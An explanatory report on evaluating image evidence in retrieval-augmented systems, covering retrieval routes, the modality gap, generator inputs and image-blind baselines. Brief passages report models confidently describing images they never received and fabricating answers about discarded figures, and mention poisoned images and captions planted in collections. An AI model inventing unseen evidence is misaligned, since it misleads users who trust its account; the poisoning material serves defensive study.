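# Evaluating image evidence in retrieval-augmented systems whose tests are built for text

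## How images enter a retrieval-augmented system and what text tests measure

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer questions from a chosen body of material. Before the model writes an answer, the system searches a collection (a firm's manuals, a hospital's guidelines, the whole of Wikipedia) and gives the model the best matches along with the question. The answers can be more current than the model's training data, and the user gets a source to check. According to *CrossModalQA* (2026), a benchmark for questions that combine text and images, most early RAG systems were designed for text questions and text collections. Many collections also hold photographs, charts, scans and screenshots. A system in which the question, the retrieved items or both may include images is called multimodal RAG. Its answering model is usually a vision-language model, which takes images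 and text as input and writes text.

Evaluation has been slower to change. Ji (2025) found in *MRAG-Suite* that most tests either used only text or gave the model a preselected image, which skips the retrieval step.

### The parts of a RAG system

The collection is the set of items the system may draw on. The retriever takes the question and returns the k items that score highest against it. The generator, a language model or vision-language model, writes the answer from the question and those k items. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, a study of false images planted in collections, write the two steps as

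$$Z_k = R(q, D), \qquad \hat{a} = M(q, Z_k)$$

where q is the question, D the collection, R the retriever, Z_k the k retrieved items, M the generator and â the answer. Whatever the generator takes from the collection has to pass through Z_k. If the right item is missing there, the generator has only its training to go on.

In an invented example, a water company keeps ten years of annual reports, and an employee asks in which month of 2023 the Northfield reservoir was lowest. The system has split the reports into passages of a few sentences each. One reads: "Northfield fell to 41% of capacity in September, its lowest point of the year." The retriever ranks that passage near the top, the generator answers "September" and cites it, and anyone who doubts the answer can check it against the passage.

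Now suppose the report doesn't contain that sentence, only a line chart titled "Northfield reservoir, 2023, % of capacity". If the system stored only text, the retriever can find at most the title, so the generator gets no data. It may decline to answer, or it may guess September, which is plausible for a reservoir in the northern hemisphere. A test that checks only the final answer would mark that guess as correct. To answer from the chart, the system has to retrieve it and the generator has to read it.

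### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Most modern retrievers rank items by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a trained network, the encoder, computes from a piece of text or an image. Training adjusts the encoder until items with related content get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

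The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results (the inner product); the bottom divides out the lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. For example, a question at (0.6, 0.8) and a passage at (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while the same question and a passage at (0.8, −0.6) score 0. The inner product equals the cosine here because all three vectors have length 1, a simplification that *Scaling Beyond Context* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multimodal RAG for documents, also describes. Real vectors contain many more numbers. *PIXELRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system that searches about 30 million screenshot tiles of Wikipedia, uses 2,048 per tile.

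An item can have a high cosine similarity to a question because both are about the same thing, even if the item doesn't answer the question. Wang and colleagues sorted the failures of ordinary text retrieval on a set of short factual questions and found that in 55.2% of the failures, the answer was in the index but ranked below the three items the generator received. Often the keyword-dense text of a Wikipedia infobox ranked first, while the paragraph with the answer ranked 60th or lower.

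### Four routes for an image

A text question can reach an image through a description of it. In caption-based retrieval, a vision-language model writes a caption for every image when the system builds its index, and the retriever compares the question with the captions. Liang and colleagues give the score of an image I as

$$S_{\text{caption}}(q, I) = \mathrm{sim}\big(E_t(q),\, E_t(c)\big), \qquad c = M_{\text{cap}}(I)$$

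where E_t is the text encoder, M_cap the captioning model, c the caption and sim a similarity function such as the cosine. The search never touches the pixels. For the reservoir, a caption like "line chart of monthly reservoir levels at Northfield, 2023" is enough to find the chart, even though it names no lowest month, provided that the system then passes the chart itself to the generator. A system that passes on only the caption has lost the answer. The captioning model also works before anyone has asked anything, so it has no way of knowing which detail will matter. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a rooster: under a captioning prompt the model's attention goes to the overall scene, and only a question about the number of toes directs it to the foot.

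Shared-embedding retrieval does without the caption. An image encoder E_v and a text encoder E_t map pictures and sentences into one common space, and the retriever compares the question's vector with the image's own:

$$S_{\text{shared}}(q, I) = \mathrm{sim}\big(E_t(q),\, E_v(I)\big)$$

The image score and the text score can disagree about the same picture, and some systems use both. Gao and colleagues describe a weighted sum, λ times the image score plus (1 − λ) times the text score. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1 according to how much they trust the image score for that item. Other systems run the image and text searches separately and pool the results.

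The older method is optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns the characters in an image into machine-readable text. It suits a scanned letter, but it would recover only the title, month names and axis numbers from the reservoir chart, not the height of the line in September. *Evaluating Modern RAG* (2026) points out that OCR also tends to flatten rows, headers and figure references into a plain run of words, so tables lose their structure. Web pages go through a similar step when a parser reduces their HTML to text. Wang and colleagues traced 36.6% of their text-retrieval failures to that step; in one case, a table of match statistics came out as a row of empty delimiters.

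How much this matters for search is visible in an experiment by Asenov, Goldwater and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval or Representation?*. They kept the retriever fixed, in the main runs a classical method called BM25 that ranks pages by the words they share with the question, and changed only the transcription. Where the transcription of a figure is poor, the figure is in their words "effectively missing from the text index". Adding even coarse descriptions of figures raised the share of questions with the right page among the first five by up to 31.1 percentage points. Part of the advantage that earlier comparisons gave to image-based retrievers may therefore be an advantage over bad transcripts. (The transcriber in their figure-heavy runs was a small vision-language model, so the line between OCR and captioning is thin here.)

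The remaining route is to store a picture of each whole page, or of a tile cut from it, and embed the picture directly. *Loud and Clear* (2026) contrasts two designs. DSE makes one vector per page, while ColPali makes one for each small patch of the page and matches the words of the question against the patches. Wang and colleagues estimated that patch vectors for their 30 million tiles would take about 6.5 terabytes of storage, compared with about 120 gigabytes for one vector per tile, and they chose the latter.

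Text remains competitive with page images. *ViDoRe V3* (Loison, Macé and colleagues, 2026) tested both on a benchmark of 26,000 document pages. On the questions that none of six models could answer without retrieval, the best text pipeline reached 52.1% accuracy, only slightly below the best page-image pipeline at 54.5% and a combination of the two at 54.7%. The best page ranking in these tests came from text search followed by a second text model that reordered the results.

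In all of these routes, what the system searches and what the generator reads are separate choices, so a system that "supports images" may never give one to the generator. Wang and colleagues varied the two choices independently. When the system searched by screenshot, giving the generator OCR text instead of the screenshot lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that text can mostly answer, and by 5.8 points on LiveVQA, a benchmark of questions about news images.

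### What a text-focused core measures

A text-focused core is the part of an evaluation in which questions, evidence and scoring are all text. The RAG track of the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared evaluations, is a good model. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 113,520,750 text passages, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long. Systems had to split their answers into sentences and cite passages. Human judges at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology completed assessments for 36 questions across 45 submissions.

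Such a core usually reports three numbers. Recall@k concerns the retriever. It is the share of questions for which a correct source is among the first k items:

$$\text{recall@}k = \frac{\text{questions with a correct source in the top } k}{\text{all questions}}$$

*A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses the name in a second common sense, the fraction of all relevant documents that appear in the top k. If four passages answer a question and the retriever finds one of them, the question scores 1 under the first definition and 0.25 under the second. The result also depends on what counts as a correct source. Wang and colleagues scored a hit when any of the top three items came from the right article, and their system reached 83.8% on SimpleQA. When they checked whether the tile with the answer was in the top three, the figure was 63.9% for answers in paragraphs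 and 34.8% for answers in tables.

Answer accuracy is the share of questions whose final answer agrees with a reference answer. Accuracy alone can't separate the collection's contribution from the model's prior knowledge. In Wang and colleagues' LiveVQA runs, the generator scored 63.6% without retrieval and 59.0% with text retrieval. Text retrieval found the right article for only 16.2% of questions, so most of the correct answers in that run can't have come from the right articles.

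A source supports a claim if it shows the claim to be true. A correct answer can have citations that don't support it. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) discusses this gap, along with ALCE and RAGAS, two methods that automate the check for text. The simplest measure is the fraction of claims that are supported, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls faithfulness. The TREC judges graded sentences, giving 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. Suppose an answer has three sentences, of which one has a citation that partly supports it, one has a citation that fully supports it, and one has no citation. Weighted precision divides the total score by the number of citations, (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75, so it penalises citations that don't fully support their sentences. Weighted recall divides the same total by the number of sentences, (0.5 + 1)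 / 3 = 0.5, so it also penalises sentences without citations. To save money, the judges read only the first citation of each sentence.

These measures all treat evidence as a string that can be quoted, searched and compared. A TREC judge reads a sentence beside a passage, and the automatic judge gets a prompt with one slot for the statement and one for the cited text. Thakur and colleagues note in a footnote that a "document" may be a PDF or an image, but all the documents they use are passages.

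Some of these tests still work for the reservoir chart. Recall@k works if the chart has an identifier in the index and someone has labelled it as the correct source. Accuracy works because the answer, "September", is a string whatever its source. The support test fails because the citation slot can hold only text such as the chart's title or caption. Neither names a month, so a careful text judge would have to grade a correct and well-sourced answer as unsupported.

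Images break the assumption in three ways. First, the answer may also be available in text, so a question meant to need the picture can be answered from a caption or the surrounding prose. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) sets out to remove this flaw in benchmark construction. Second, the scorer may misread the image, because an automatic scorer that takes in pixels is itself a vision-language model. In 40% of the 50 wrong answers that Ji inspected, the answering model had the right image but misread or ignored it. Third, text filters do not inspect pixels. When Liang and colleagues ran text checks on machine-written captions of 180 doctored images, the checks blocked only 22.78%.

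## Tracing image routes and choosing how to represent images

Evaluating a multimodal RAG system starts with listing the routes by which images can reach the generator, and four are common. Users attach photographs and screenshots to their questions. PDFs and slide decks in the collection contain figures. Web pages contain pictures, and also charts that a browser draws only when someone opens the page. A system with tools, such as a browser the model can operate, may take screenshots while working on an answer. User uploads and tool screenshots never pass through the retriever, so recall@k doesn't cover them and they need separate tests.

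For images in the collection, the decisive step is ingestion, in which the system turns files into index entries. It can drop an image, run OCR on it, write a caption for it, or keep the pixels. Many systems do different things on different routes. For the invented water company of the previous section, the inventory might look like this:

| Route | What the system does with the image | What the generator receives |
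|---|---|---|
| Photo of a gauge, uploaded with a question | Passes it on | Pixels |
| Charts in the annual reports (PDF) | Drops them | The surrounding text |
| Scanned letters | Runs OCR | Characters |
| Maps on the company's web pages | Writes captions | Captions |
| Screenshots from a browsing tool | Passes them on | Pixels |

A system's label does not reliably indicate its entry in the last column. In *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence*, Shanivendra (2026) calls a system for tax documents multimodal because it takes in scans and tables, but it converts everything to text at ingestion, so its generator never receives an image. The "text-only" system in *UniDoc-Bench* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) searches text passages but then gives the generator the images linked to them.

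The surest way to fill in the table is to follow a test image through each route. The evaluator adds a page with a chart showing a value that doesn't appear in any text, asks for that value, and saves the index entry, the list of retrieved items and the final request to the model. The evaluator then checks whether the request contains any pixels and at what resolution, because the axis numbers are unreadable in a chart shrunk to a thumbnail.

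### What share of questions needs a figure

The inventory shows where images enter the system but not how often questions depend on them. At the water company, an evaluator draws 200 questions at random from the system's log, looks up the answer to each in the collection, and marks those whose answer requires a figure. A question doesn't count if a caption or paragraph also gives the answer; the next section covers how to check that. The evaluator marks 24 questions, so an estimated 12% of questions (24/200) require a figure.

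Another 200 questions would give a somewhat different count. A Wilson interval expresses that uncertainty:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the observed share, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p̂ = 0.12 and n = 200, the interval is 8.2% to 17.2%. The formula also works for a count of zero. If none of the 200 questions had needed a figure, the interval would have run from 0% to 1.9%.

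The log of a text-only system probably understates the demand for answers about charts, because people stop asking about charts once they learn that the system can't read them. Asking a few users what they look up by hand is a quick way to check.

### When ingestion drops the figures

Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *FATHOMS-RAG*, measured how a system handles questions about figures when it has no figures. They wrote 93 questions about eight papers on AI and machine learning. Some questions need only text, while others need a table, an image or a combination, in a few cases across several papers. Their text-only pipeline ignored images, figures and tables at ingestion. It extracted the text of each PDF, split it into 1,024-character chunks and gave the generator the three best matches.

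Each question had a list of phrases that a complete answer must contain, and correctness was the fraction of those phrases that appeared in the answer. A classifier sorted answers into statements and abstentions, such as "I cannot answer from the given context". Statements that lacked any required phrase counted as hallucinations, but abstentions did not.

Across six open models, correctness ranged from 0.07 to 0.29 on image questions, compared with 0.36 to 0.63 on text questions. Hallucination rates on image questions ranged from 0.36 to 0.86, meaning the models often gave confident answers about figures the system had discarded. The 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss and the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, both scored 0.07 for correctness on image questions, but gpt-oss abstained on more than half of them, while Gemma fabricated answers to 86%.

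The 12% of the water company's questions that need a figure could produce many wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B had a hallucination rate of 0.64 on image questions. If the company's system had the same rate, about 77 of the roughly 120 figure questions in every 1,000 would get a confident wrong answer, and a text-focused core would include none of those 77.

The rates are rough. The scores on image questions move in steps of about 0.07, which suggests there were only 14 questions. One reviewer checked a sample of the results and found that the classifier had missed some abstentions, such as "the provided excerpt does not contain", so the rates for the text-only pipeline are probably somewhat too high. The main finding holds despite both problems, because a pipeline that discards figures cannot answer from them.

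Hildebrand and colleagues also tried a pipeline that ran OCR on every page and recovered table structure. For Llama 3.3 70B, correctness on image questions rose from 0.21 to 0.36 and hallucinations fell from 0.64 to 0.14. OCR doesn't explain all of the improvement, because this pipeline also hardly had to search. It used information attached to the question to pick the right documents and put up to 15,000 characters of their content into the prompt. Correctness on pure text questions also rose, from 0.62 to 0.78. Four commercial models that take images as input, among them Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, scored 0.64 to 0.86 on the image questions, although only the vendors can see how those services handle retrieval.

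### Searching by text, by page image or by both

Once the figures are in the collection, someone has to choose how the system will search for them. Peng and colleagues compared the options on 70,000 PDF pages from eight fields, including finance, law and healthcare. Their 1,600 questions are split equally among those that need only text, only an image, both, or a table. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked them against the sources, and human annotators reviewed and corrected the whole set.

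Each system retrieved ten items and passed them to GPT-4.1. A model then judged completeness, the share of the reference answer's facts that appear in the system's answer.

| What the system searches | Recall@10 | Completeness, all questions | Text-only questions | Image-only questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text passages (linked images passed on) | 79.0% | 61.9% | 70.0% | 61.6% |
| Page images | 82.1% | 52.7% | 58.8% | 48.6% |
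| Both, in one shared space (GME model) | 85.5% | 63.9% | 77.1% | 46.2% |
| Both, in two separate searches with pooled results | 86.4% | 65.4% | 69.5% | 61.9% |

Pooling two separate searches scored highest overall, but only slightly higher than text search. The paper's introduction also gives different totals: 68.4% for pooled searches, 65.3% for text, 64.1% for the shared space and 54.5% for page images. These totals reverse the order of text and the shared space. Differences of two or three points are therefore too small to choose between systems here.

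The text row does so well on image questions because, although the system searches only by text, GPT-4.1 also receives the figures that belong to each passage it finds. The parser had replaced each figure in the passage with a tag, its caption and its parsed content, so the search had text to match. The text-only pipeline in *FATHOMS-RAG* had neither this text nor the images.

Page-image search found the right page for image-only questions more often than text search (87.8% against 72.4%) but led to less complete answers. Peng and colleagues suggest two causes. GPT-4.1 worked better with extracted text and cropped figures than with pictures of whole pages, and only 16.6% of the retrieved page images were relevant, compared with 27.3% of the text passages. However, on ViDoRe V3, the benchmark discussed in the previous section, the best page-image pipeline slightly outperformed the best text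 pipeline.

The overall column also depends on the mix of questions. Only 12% of the water company's questions need a figure. If results on the other 88% match those on the text-only questions, weighting the last two columns by these shares gives 73.4% for the shared space, 69.0% for text search, 68.6% for pooled searches and 57.6% for page images. The shared space now scores highest, although it is the worst of the four on figure questions. An evaluator who reports only the weighted average would recommend it and miss this weakness, so the results need to report figure questions separately.

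The choice of generator mattered more than most of these differences. With pooled searches, completeness was 65.4% for GPT-4.1, 69.0% for GPT-5 and 77.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones will probably score higher. But even when Claude Sonnet 4.5 received exactly the right passages, figures and tables, it reached only 75.6% on image-only questions, compared with 92.3% on text-only questions.

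### The modality gap

Searching text and images in one shared space has a known weakness. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to describe it. They studied CLIP, a widely used pair of encoders from OpenAI that maps images and text into a common space, and found that the image vectors and the text vectors lie in two completely separate regions. They called this the modality gap. To measure it, they took 5,000 photographs with their captions and subtracted the average text vector from the average image vector:

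$$\vec{\Delta}_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

Here x_i is the vector of image i and y_i is the vector of its caption. The difference has length 0.82. Every vector has length 1, so two vectors can be at most 2 apart.

*Mind the Gap* traces the separation to the encoders' state before training. A deep network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In one untrained image network, pairs of outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. CLIP has two encoders with different random weights, so it starts with two different cones.

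Training then leaves the cones apart. CLIP learns by contrastive training: for each image it must pick the matching caption out of a batch, and for each caption the matching image. The candidates in each comparison are therefore all text or all images. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in the Text*, show why such comparisons can't put text scores and image scores on the same scale. If every candidate's score shifts by the same amount c, the probability of the correct candidate stays the same:

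$$\frac{e^{(s^{+}+c)/\tau}}{\sum_{d} e^{(s_d+c)/\tau}} = \frac{e^{s^{+}/\tau}}{\sum_{d} e^{s_d/\tau}}$$

In this formula, s⁺ is the score of the correct candidate, s_d the score of candidate d, and τ a constant that sets how sharply the model distinguishes between scores. A model can thus rank images perfectly against other images, and text against other text, while scoring all text higher than all images.

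Researchers still disagree about what causes the modality gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists competing explanations, including too little training and captions that contain less information than their images. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which moving the image and text vectors closer together raised the training loss, so training keeps them apart in at least some settings.

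#### How an irrelevant passage can outrank the right image

Suppose vectors had only three numbers. The first is high for text and zero for images, the second stands for reservoir levels and the third for staff parking. An employee asks about the Northfield reservoir, and the collection holds these items:

| Item | Vector | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|
| The question (text) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | |
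| Chart of reservoir levels (image) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Passage on staff parking (text) | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 |
| Photograph of the car park (image) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

The chart ranks first among the images by a wide margin. But when images and passages are ranked together, the parking passage comes first, and its whole score comes from the number that marks it as text (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). If the retriever returns only a few items and the collection contains many passages, the chart may never reach the generator.

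Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, found the same thing in CLIP. For the query "Mountain Fuji", CLIP ranked a picture of the mountain below the unrelated sentence "this is a great paper". They then measured the effect by replacing a growing share of the documents in a text collection with screenshots of the same text. A retriever that treated both forms alike would score the same at every proportion. They used NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant items rank near the top of the first ten results. CLIP scored 0.22 with text only and 0.36 with screenshots only. With 99% screenshots it scored 0.02, because the few remaining text documents took the top places whether or not they were relevant.

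To test this explanation, Li and colleagues gave every screenshot a similarity of zero, which ranks them all below the text. The resulting curve closely matched the real one.

They correct this by subtracting the average text vector from every text vector and the average image vector from every image vector. In the toy example, suppose the topics cancel out over the whole collection, so the average text vector is (0.8, 0, 0) and the average image vector is (0, 0, 0). The question then becomes (0, 0.6, 0) and the parking passage becomes (0, 0, 0.6). The question now has a cosine of 1 with the chart and 0 with the passage. In the experiments, the correction flattened the curve, and it raised NDCG@10 by up to 26 percentage points on a benchmark of mixed collections.

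More recent work suggests that this correction is only a partial fix. Sun and colleagues tested older CLIP-style encoders alongside newer embedding models built on vision-language models. Each model first searched the original image collections of six document benchmarks and then a single pool that merged all six and mixed text, images and combinations of the two. Average NDCG@10, here on a scale of 0 to 100, changed as follows:

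| Retriever | Images only | Mixed pool | Mixed pool, averages subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 36.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 40.9 | 3.8 | 17.1 |
| Jina-CLIP v2 | 51.4 | 42.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding 8B | 83.5 | 47.2 | not reported |

Part of the drop must come from the larger pool, since more candidates make any search harder. To control for pool size, Sun and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they added either irrelevant Wikipedia passages or an equal number of irrelevant Wikipedia images to image collections. In every model they tried, the images did little harm while the passages caused a sharp decline. They attribute this more to a bias toward text in the models than to the geometric distance between the two groups. For someone running an evaluation, the cause matters less than the fact that a score on an image-only benchmark doesn't predict how a retriever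 will do on a mixed collection.

Two measures reduce the problem without retraining. The first is to store an image and a short summary of it as a single entry. Sun and colleagues found that the drop became smaller as more entries combined the two. This needs care with CLIP, because Li and colleagues found that averaging uncorrected text and image vectors could work worse than using either alone. The second measure is to search text and images separately and reserve places for each. The pooled system in *UniDoc-Bench* always took five passages and five page images, so text could not displace all the images.

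The gap may also explain an odd result in *UniDoc-Bench*. On image-only questions, recall@10 was almost the same for the shared space (90.9%) and for pooled searches (92.0%), but completeness was 46.2% for the shared space and 61.9% for pooled searches. Peng and colleagues counted any item retrieved from the right page as a hit, so a text passage counted even if the generator never saw the figure beside it. If the shared space favoured text, it would get such hits and still fail the question. Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation, so it remains a guess. An evaluator can avoid the ambiguity by counting a hit on a figure question only when the figure itself is retrieved.

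### What to give the generator

After retrieval, the generator can read the image itself or text that stands in for it. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Generation for Document Question Answering* (Dong, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two using MMDocRAG, a benchmark of 4,055 questions about 222 documents that average 67 pages. To keep retrieval from affecting the comparison, every model received the same 12 passages and 8 images for a question, with the relevant ones mixed among similar but irrelevant ones. The images came either as pixels or as detailed descriptions that a strong vision-language model wrote in advance.

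The comparison uses two scores. Selection F1 combines the share of chosen candidates that were relevant with the share of relevant candidates that the model chose. The answer score is a model's rating from 0 to 5, averaged over fluency, citations, fit between text and images, reasoning and factual accuracy.

| Model | Selection F1, pixels | Selection F1, descriptions | Answer score, pixels | Answer score, descriptions | Input tokens, pixels / descriptions |
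|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2 | 68.3 | 4.14 | 4.07 | 6,600 / 3,400 |
| GPT-4o | 62.6 | 57.2 | 3.74 | 3.69 | 6,400 / 3,400 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 | 65.1 | 3.88 | 3.79 | 3,700 / 3,600 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 62.0 | 62.8 | 3.31 | 3.51 | 3,800 / 3,600 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 29.0 | 40.8 | 3.12 | 3.39 | 14,200 / 3,400 |

The strongest models did slightly better with pixels than with descriptions, but pixels took up to twice as many input tokens. Smaller models often did much better with descriptions. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL reached a selection F1 of 16.6 with pixels, while its text-only counterpart reached 45.8 with descriptions. Small models perform poorly on long inputs full of images, and they also benefit from the visual ability of the larger model that wrote the descriptions. A team that must use a small generator can therefore run a large model once per image at ingestion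 to write the descriptions.

The benchmark's mix of evidence probably favors descriptions. About two thirds of the questions draw on a table and only 16% on a chart. A description can capture almost everything in a table, but it can hardly do the same for a dense line chart or a photograph. The small advantage of pixels in the table above may well be larger in a collection of such images.

Descriptions clearly beat OCR. Across nine models, replacing the OCR text of images with descriptions raised the F1 for selecting images from 59.8 to 66.3 and the answer score from 3.39 to 3.53. The descriptions were about 50% longer than the OCR text for tables and 2.8 times longer for figures, where much of the content isn't text.

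For a strong model such as GPT-4.1, the choice between pixels and descriptions matters much less than good retrieval. When Dong and colleagues replaced the prepared candidates with the results of a single text retriever, GPT-4.1's answer score fell from 4.14 to 3.53. Switching from pixels to descriptions had lowered it by only 0.07. A team with a similarly strong model and limited time should first make sure that retrieval finds the right figures.

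Descriptions have a drawback that these scores don't capture. Shanivendra argues that a model-written summary can omit a qualifier, misread how the rows and columns of a table relate, or leave out a detail that later decides the case. If the system then cites the summary, the user is checking the answer against another model's output and not against the document. A tax table with a footnote that limits a deduction to certain filers is the kind of case he has in mind. (Captions and other text attached to an image are also a place for attackers to plant false statements, which a later section takes up.)

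His own system indexes only text taken directly from the source. It turns each table row into a sentence that repeats the column headings, so a figure of 400 stays attached to the words that explain it. In a human review, the cited text fully supported the claim in 94.5% of cases. But he did not run a summary-based system on the same 55 questions, so his case against summaries rests on reasoning, not a measured difference. His approach also loses anything OCR can't transcribe.

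For most collections, it makes sense to search descriptions of the images but give the original images to the generator and the user. The water company could index a description of each chart, run a separate image search alongside the text search, and pass the chart itself to a generator that reads images well. The answer would cite the chart and its page. If a description contained a mistake, the search could miss the chart, but the generator wouldn't take a false value from the description. For scanned letters, OCR is cheaper and usually sufficient if the system keeps a link to the scan. Image vectors are easiest to justify for photographs, because nobody can list in advance everything a user might ask about them.

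The company should test such a design on its own figure questions before adopting it, but 24 questions aren't enough. If a system answers half of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 20 percentage points. Cutting the margin to 10 points takes about 96 figure questions. If 12% of logged questions are about figures, the evaluator would have to go through about 800 to find that many, so writing new ones is usually less work.

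## Writing questions that only the image can answer

The water company needs about 96 figure questions and its log supplied only 24, so someone has to write the rest. It is easy to write a chart question that a system can answer without the chart. For example, a system could answer "In which month of 2023 was the Northfield reservoir lowest?" from a model-written caption that reads "levels fall to a low in September", or from a paragraph thirty pages later that mentions "the September minimum". The report may also have been in the answering model's training data, or the model may guess correctly.

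An evaluator can find answers leaked in captions and nearby text by searching the collection. Prior knowledge is inside the model, so the evaluator has to run the model without the image to detect it. In this report, a question is image-dependent if its answer is in the pixels and in no text the system can retrieve. The image-blind baseline is the same system's score on the same questions with the images withheld.

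### What models score without images

Blind tests go back to the early visual question answering benchmarks. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the VQA benchmark came with question-only baselines. On the multiple-choice benchmark Visual7W, models given only the question and candidate answers were competitive with models also given the picture. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that researchers responded by rebalancing the data in 2017 and, in 2018, building test sets that expose models which rely on the most common answers.

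The problem has returned with language models that store far more knowledge. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 widely used image benchmarks, with eight tries per question. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a collection of college-level problems. Yuan and colleagues removed 40.7% of all the questions because the models answered them correctly too often without the image.

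In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. They often described images they had not been given and reasoned from those descriptions, so a reader could not tell from the explanation that the image was missing. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out test, it outscored every frontier model they tried and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

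Figures like 70–80% include a good deal of luck. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of questions correctly without images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. But random choice among five options gives 20%. The model scored 23.8 points above that level without images and 41.5 points above it with them, so after correcting for chance it still kept 57%. With yes/no questions, the correction can remove the whole effect. In one test in *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the LLaVA model's accuracy fell from 0.94 with images to 0.50, the level of chance, without them. It kept 53% of its accuracy by answering "no" every time.

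Some benchmarks do depend on their images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, six open models lost 34 to 61 percentage points without the images. Leakage therefore depends on how people write the questions.

Brown and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, from statistical patterns in the test itself. In VSI-Bench, a benchmark on spatial understanding, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". To find such patterns, they trained a text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and answers, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this with a different fifth until every question had been tested. Training raised the score on VSI-Bench from 24.7 to 42.7 but barely changed it on MMMU (34.2 before, 33.6 after). GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, so the MMMU questions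 that can be answered this way depend mostly on knowledge.

The company's 96 questions are too few to train on, but it can count how often each answer occurs. If 40 questions ask which month was lowest and the answer to 30 of them is September, a system that always answers "September" scores 75% on them.

### From the image crop to a checked question

Whoever writes a question about a figure should see only the cropped figure, without its caption or the surrounding page. *VisR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of long multilingual documents, filtered out decorative figures and gave GPT-4o only the image to write from. In *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, Jonah and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write the questions because it belongs to none of the model families they were testing. They also removed wording that revealed the source document or the kind of evidence,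 and then reviewed every question by hand.

A question has to be specific enough to search with. "Which month is lowest in the chart?" fits hundreds of charts. Naming the report and page would fix that, but real users rarely know the page, and the name makes the search too easy. In *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found both problems in earlier benchmarks. To build their own benchmark, they ran each draft question through two retrievers, which each returned ten pages, and had a vision-language model mark the pages that directly answered the question. If the model marked more than five pages, it added a distinguishing detail to the question, and they repeated the search.

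The next step is to look for the answer in the figure's caption and in everything else the system can retrieve as text, including OCR output, tables and machine-written captions. A plain string search returns irrelevant matches and misses other wordings of the answer. "September" occurs on many pages that have nothing to do with Northfield, while "Sept." or "the month before the October rains" reveals the answer without matching the search. Someone has to read the matches, and a language model can help check the text that didn't match. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations with images, gives a text-only judge the conversation and rejects any question the judge can answer from it. The instructions tell the judge to ignore educated guesses, so the filter finds text leaks but can't rule out questions that can be answered by guessing, even though *MemLens* presents it as a guarantee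 against those too.

Model runs cover what the search can't. Four of them separate the possible explanations of a correct answer:

| Run | What the generator receives | What a correct answer points to |
|---|---|---|
| Closed book | The question | Prior knowledge or a guess |
| Image-blind baseline | The question and retrieved text, including captions | Any of these, or a leak in the text |
| Full system | The question, retrieved text and retrieved images | Any of these, or successful use of an image |
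| Correct image supplied | The question and the right image | Prior knowledge, or the ability to read this image |

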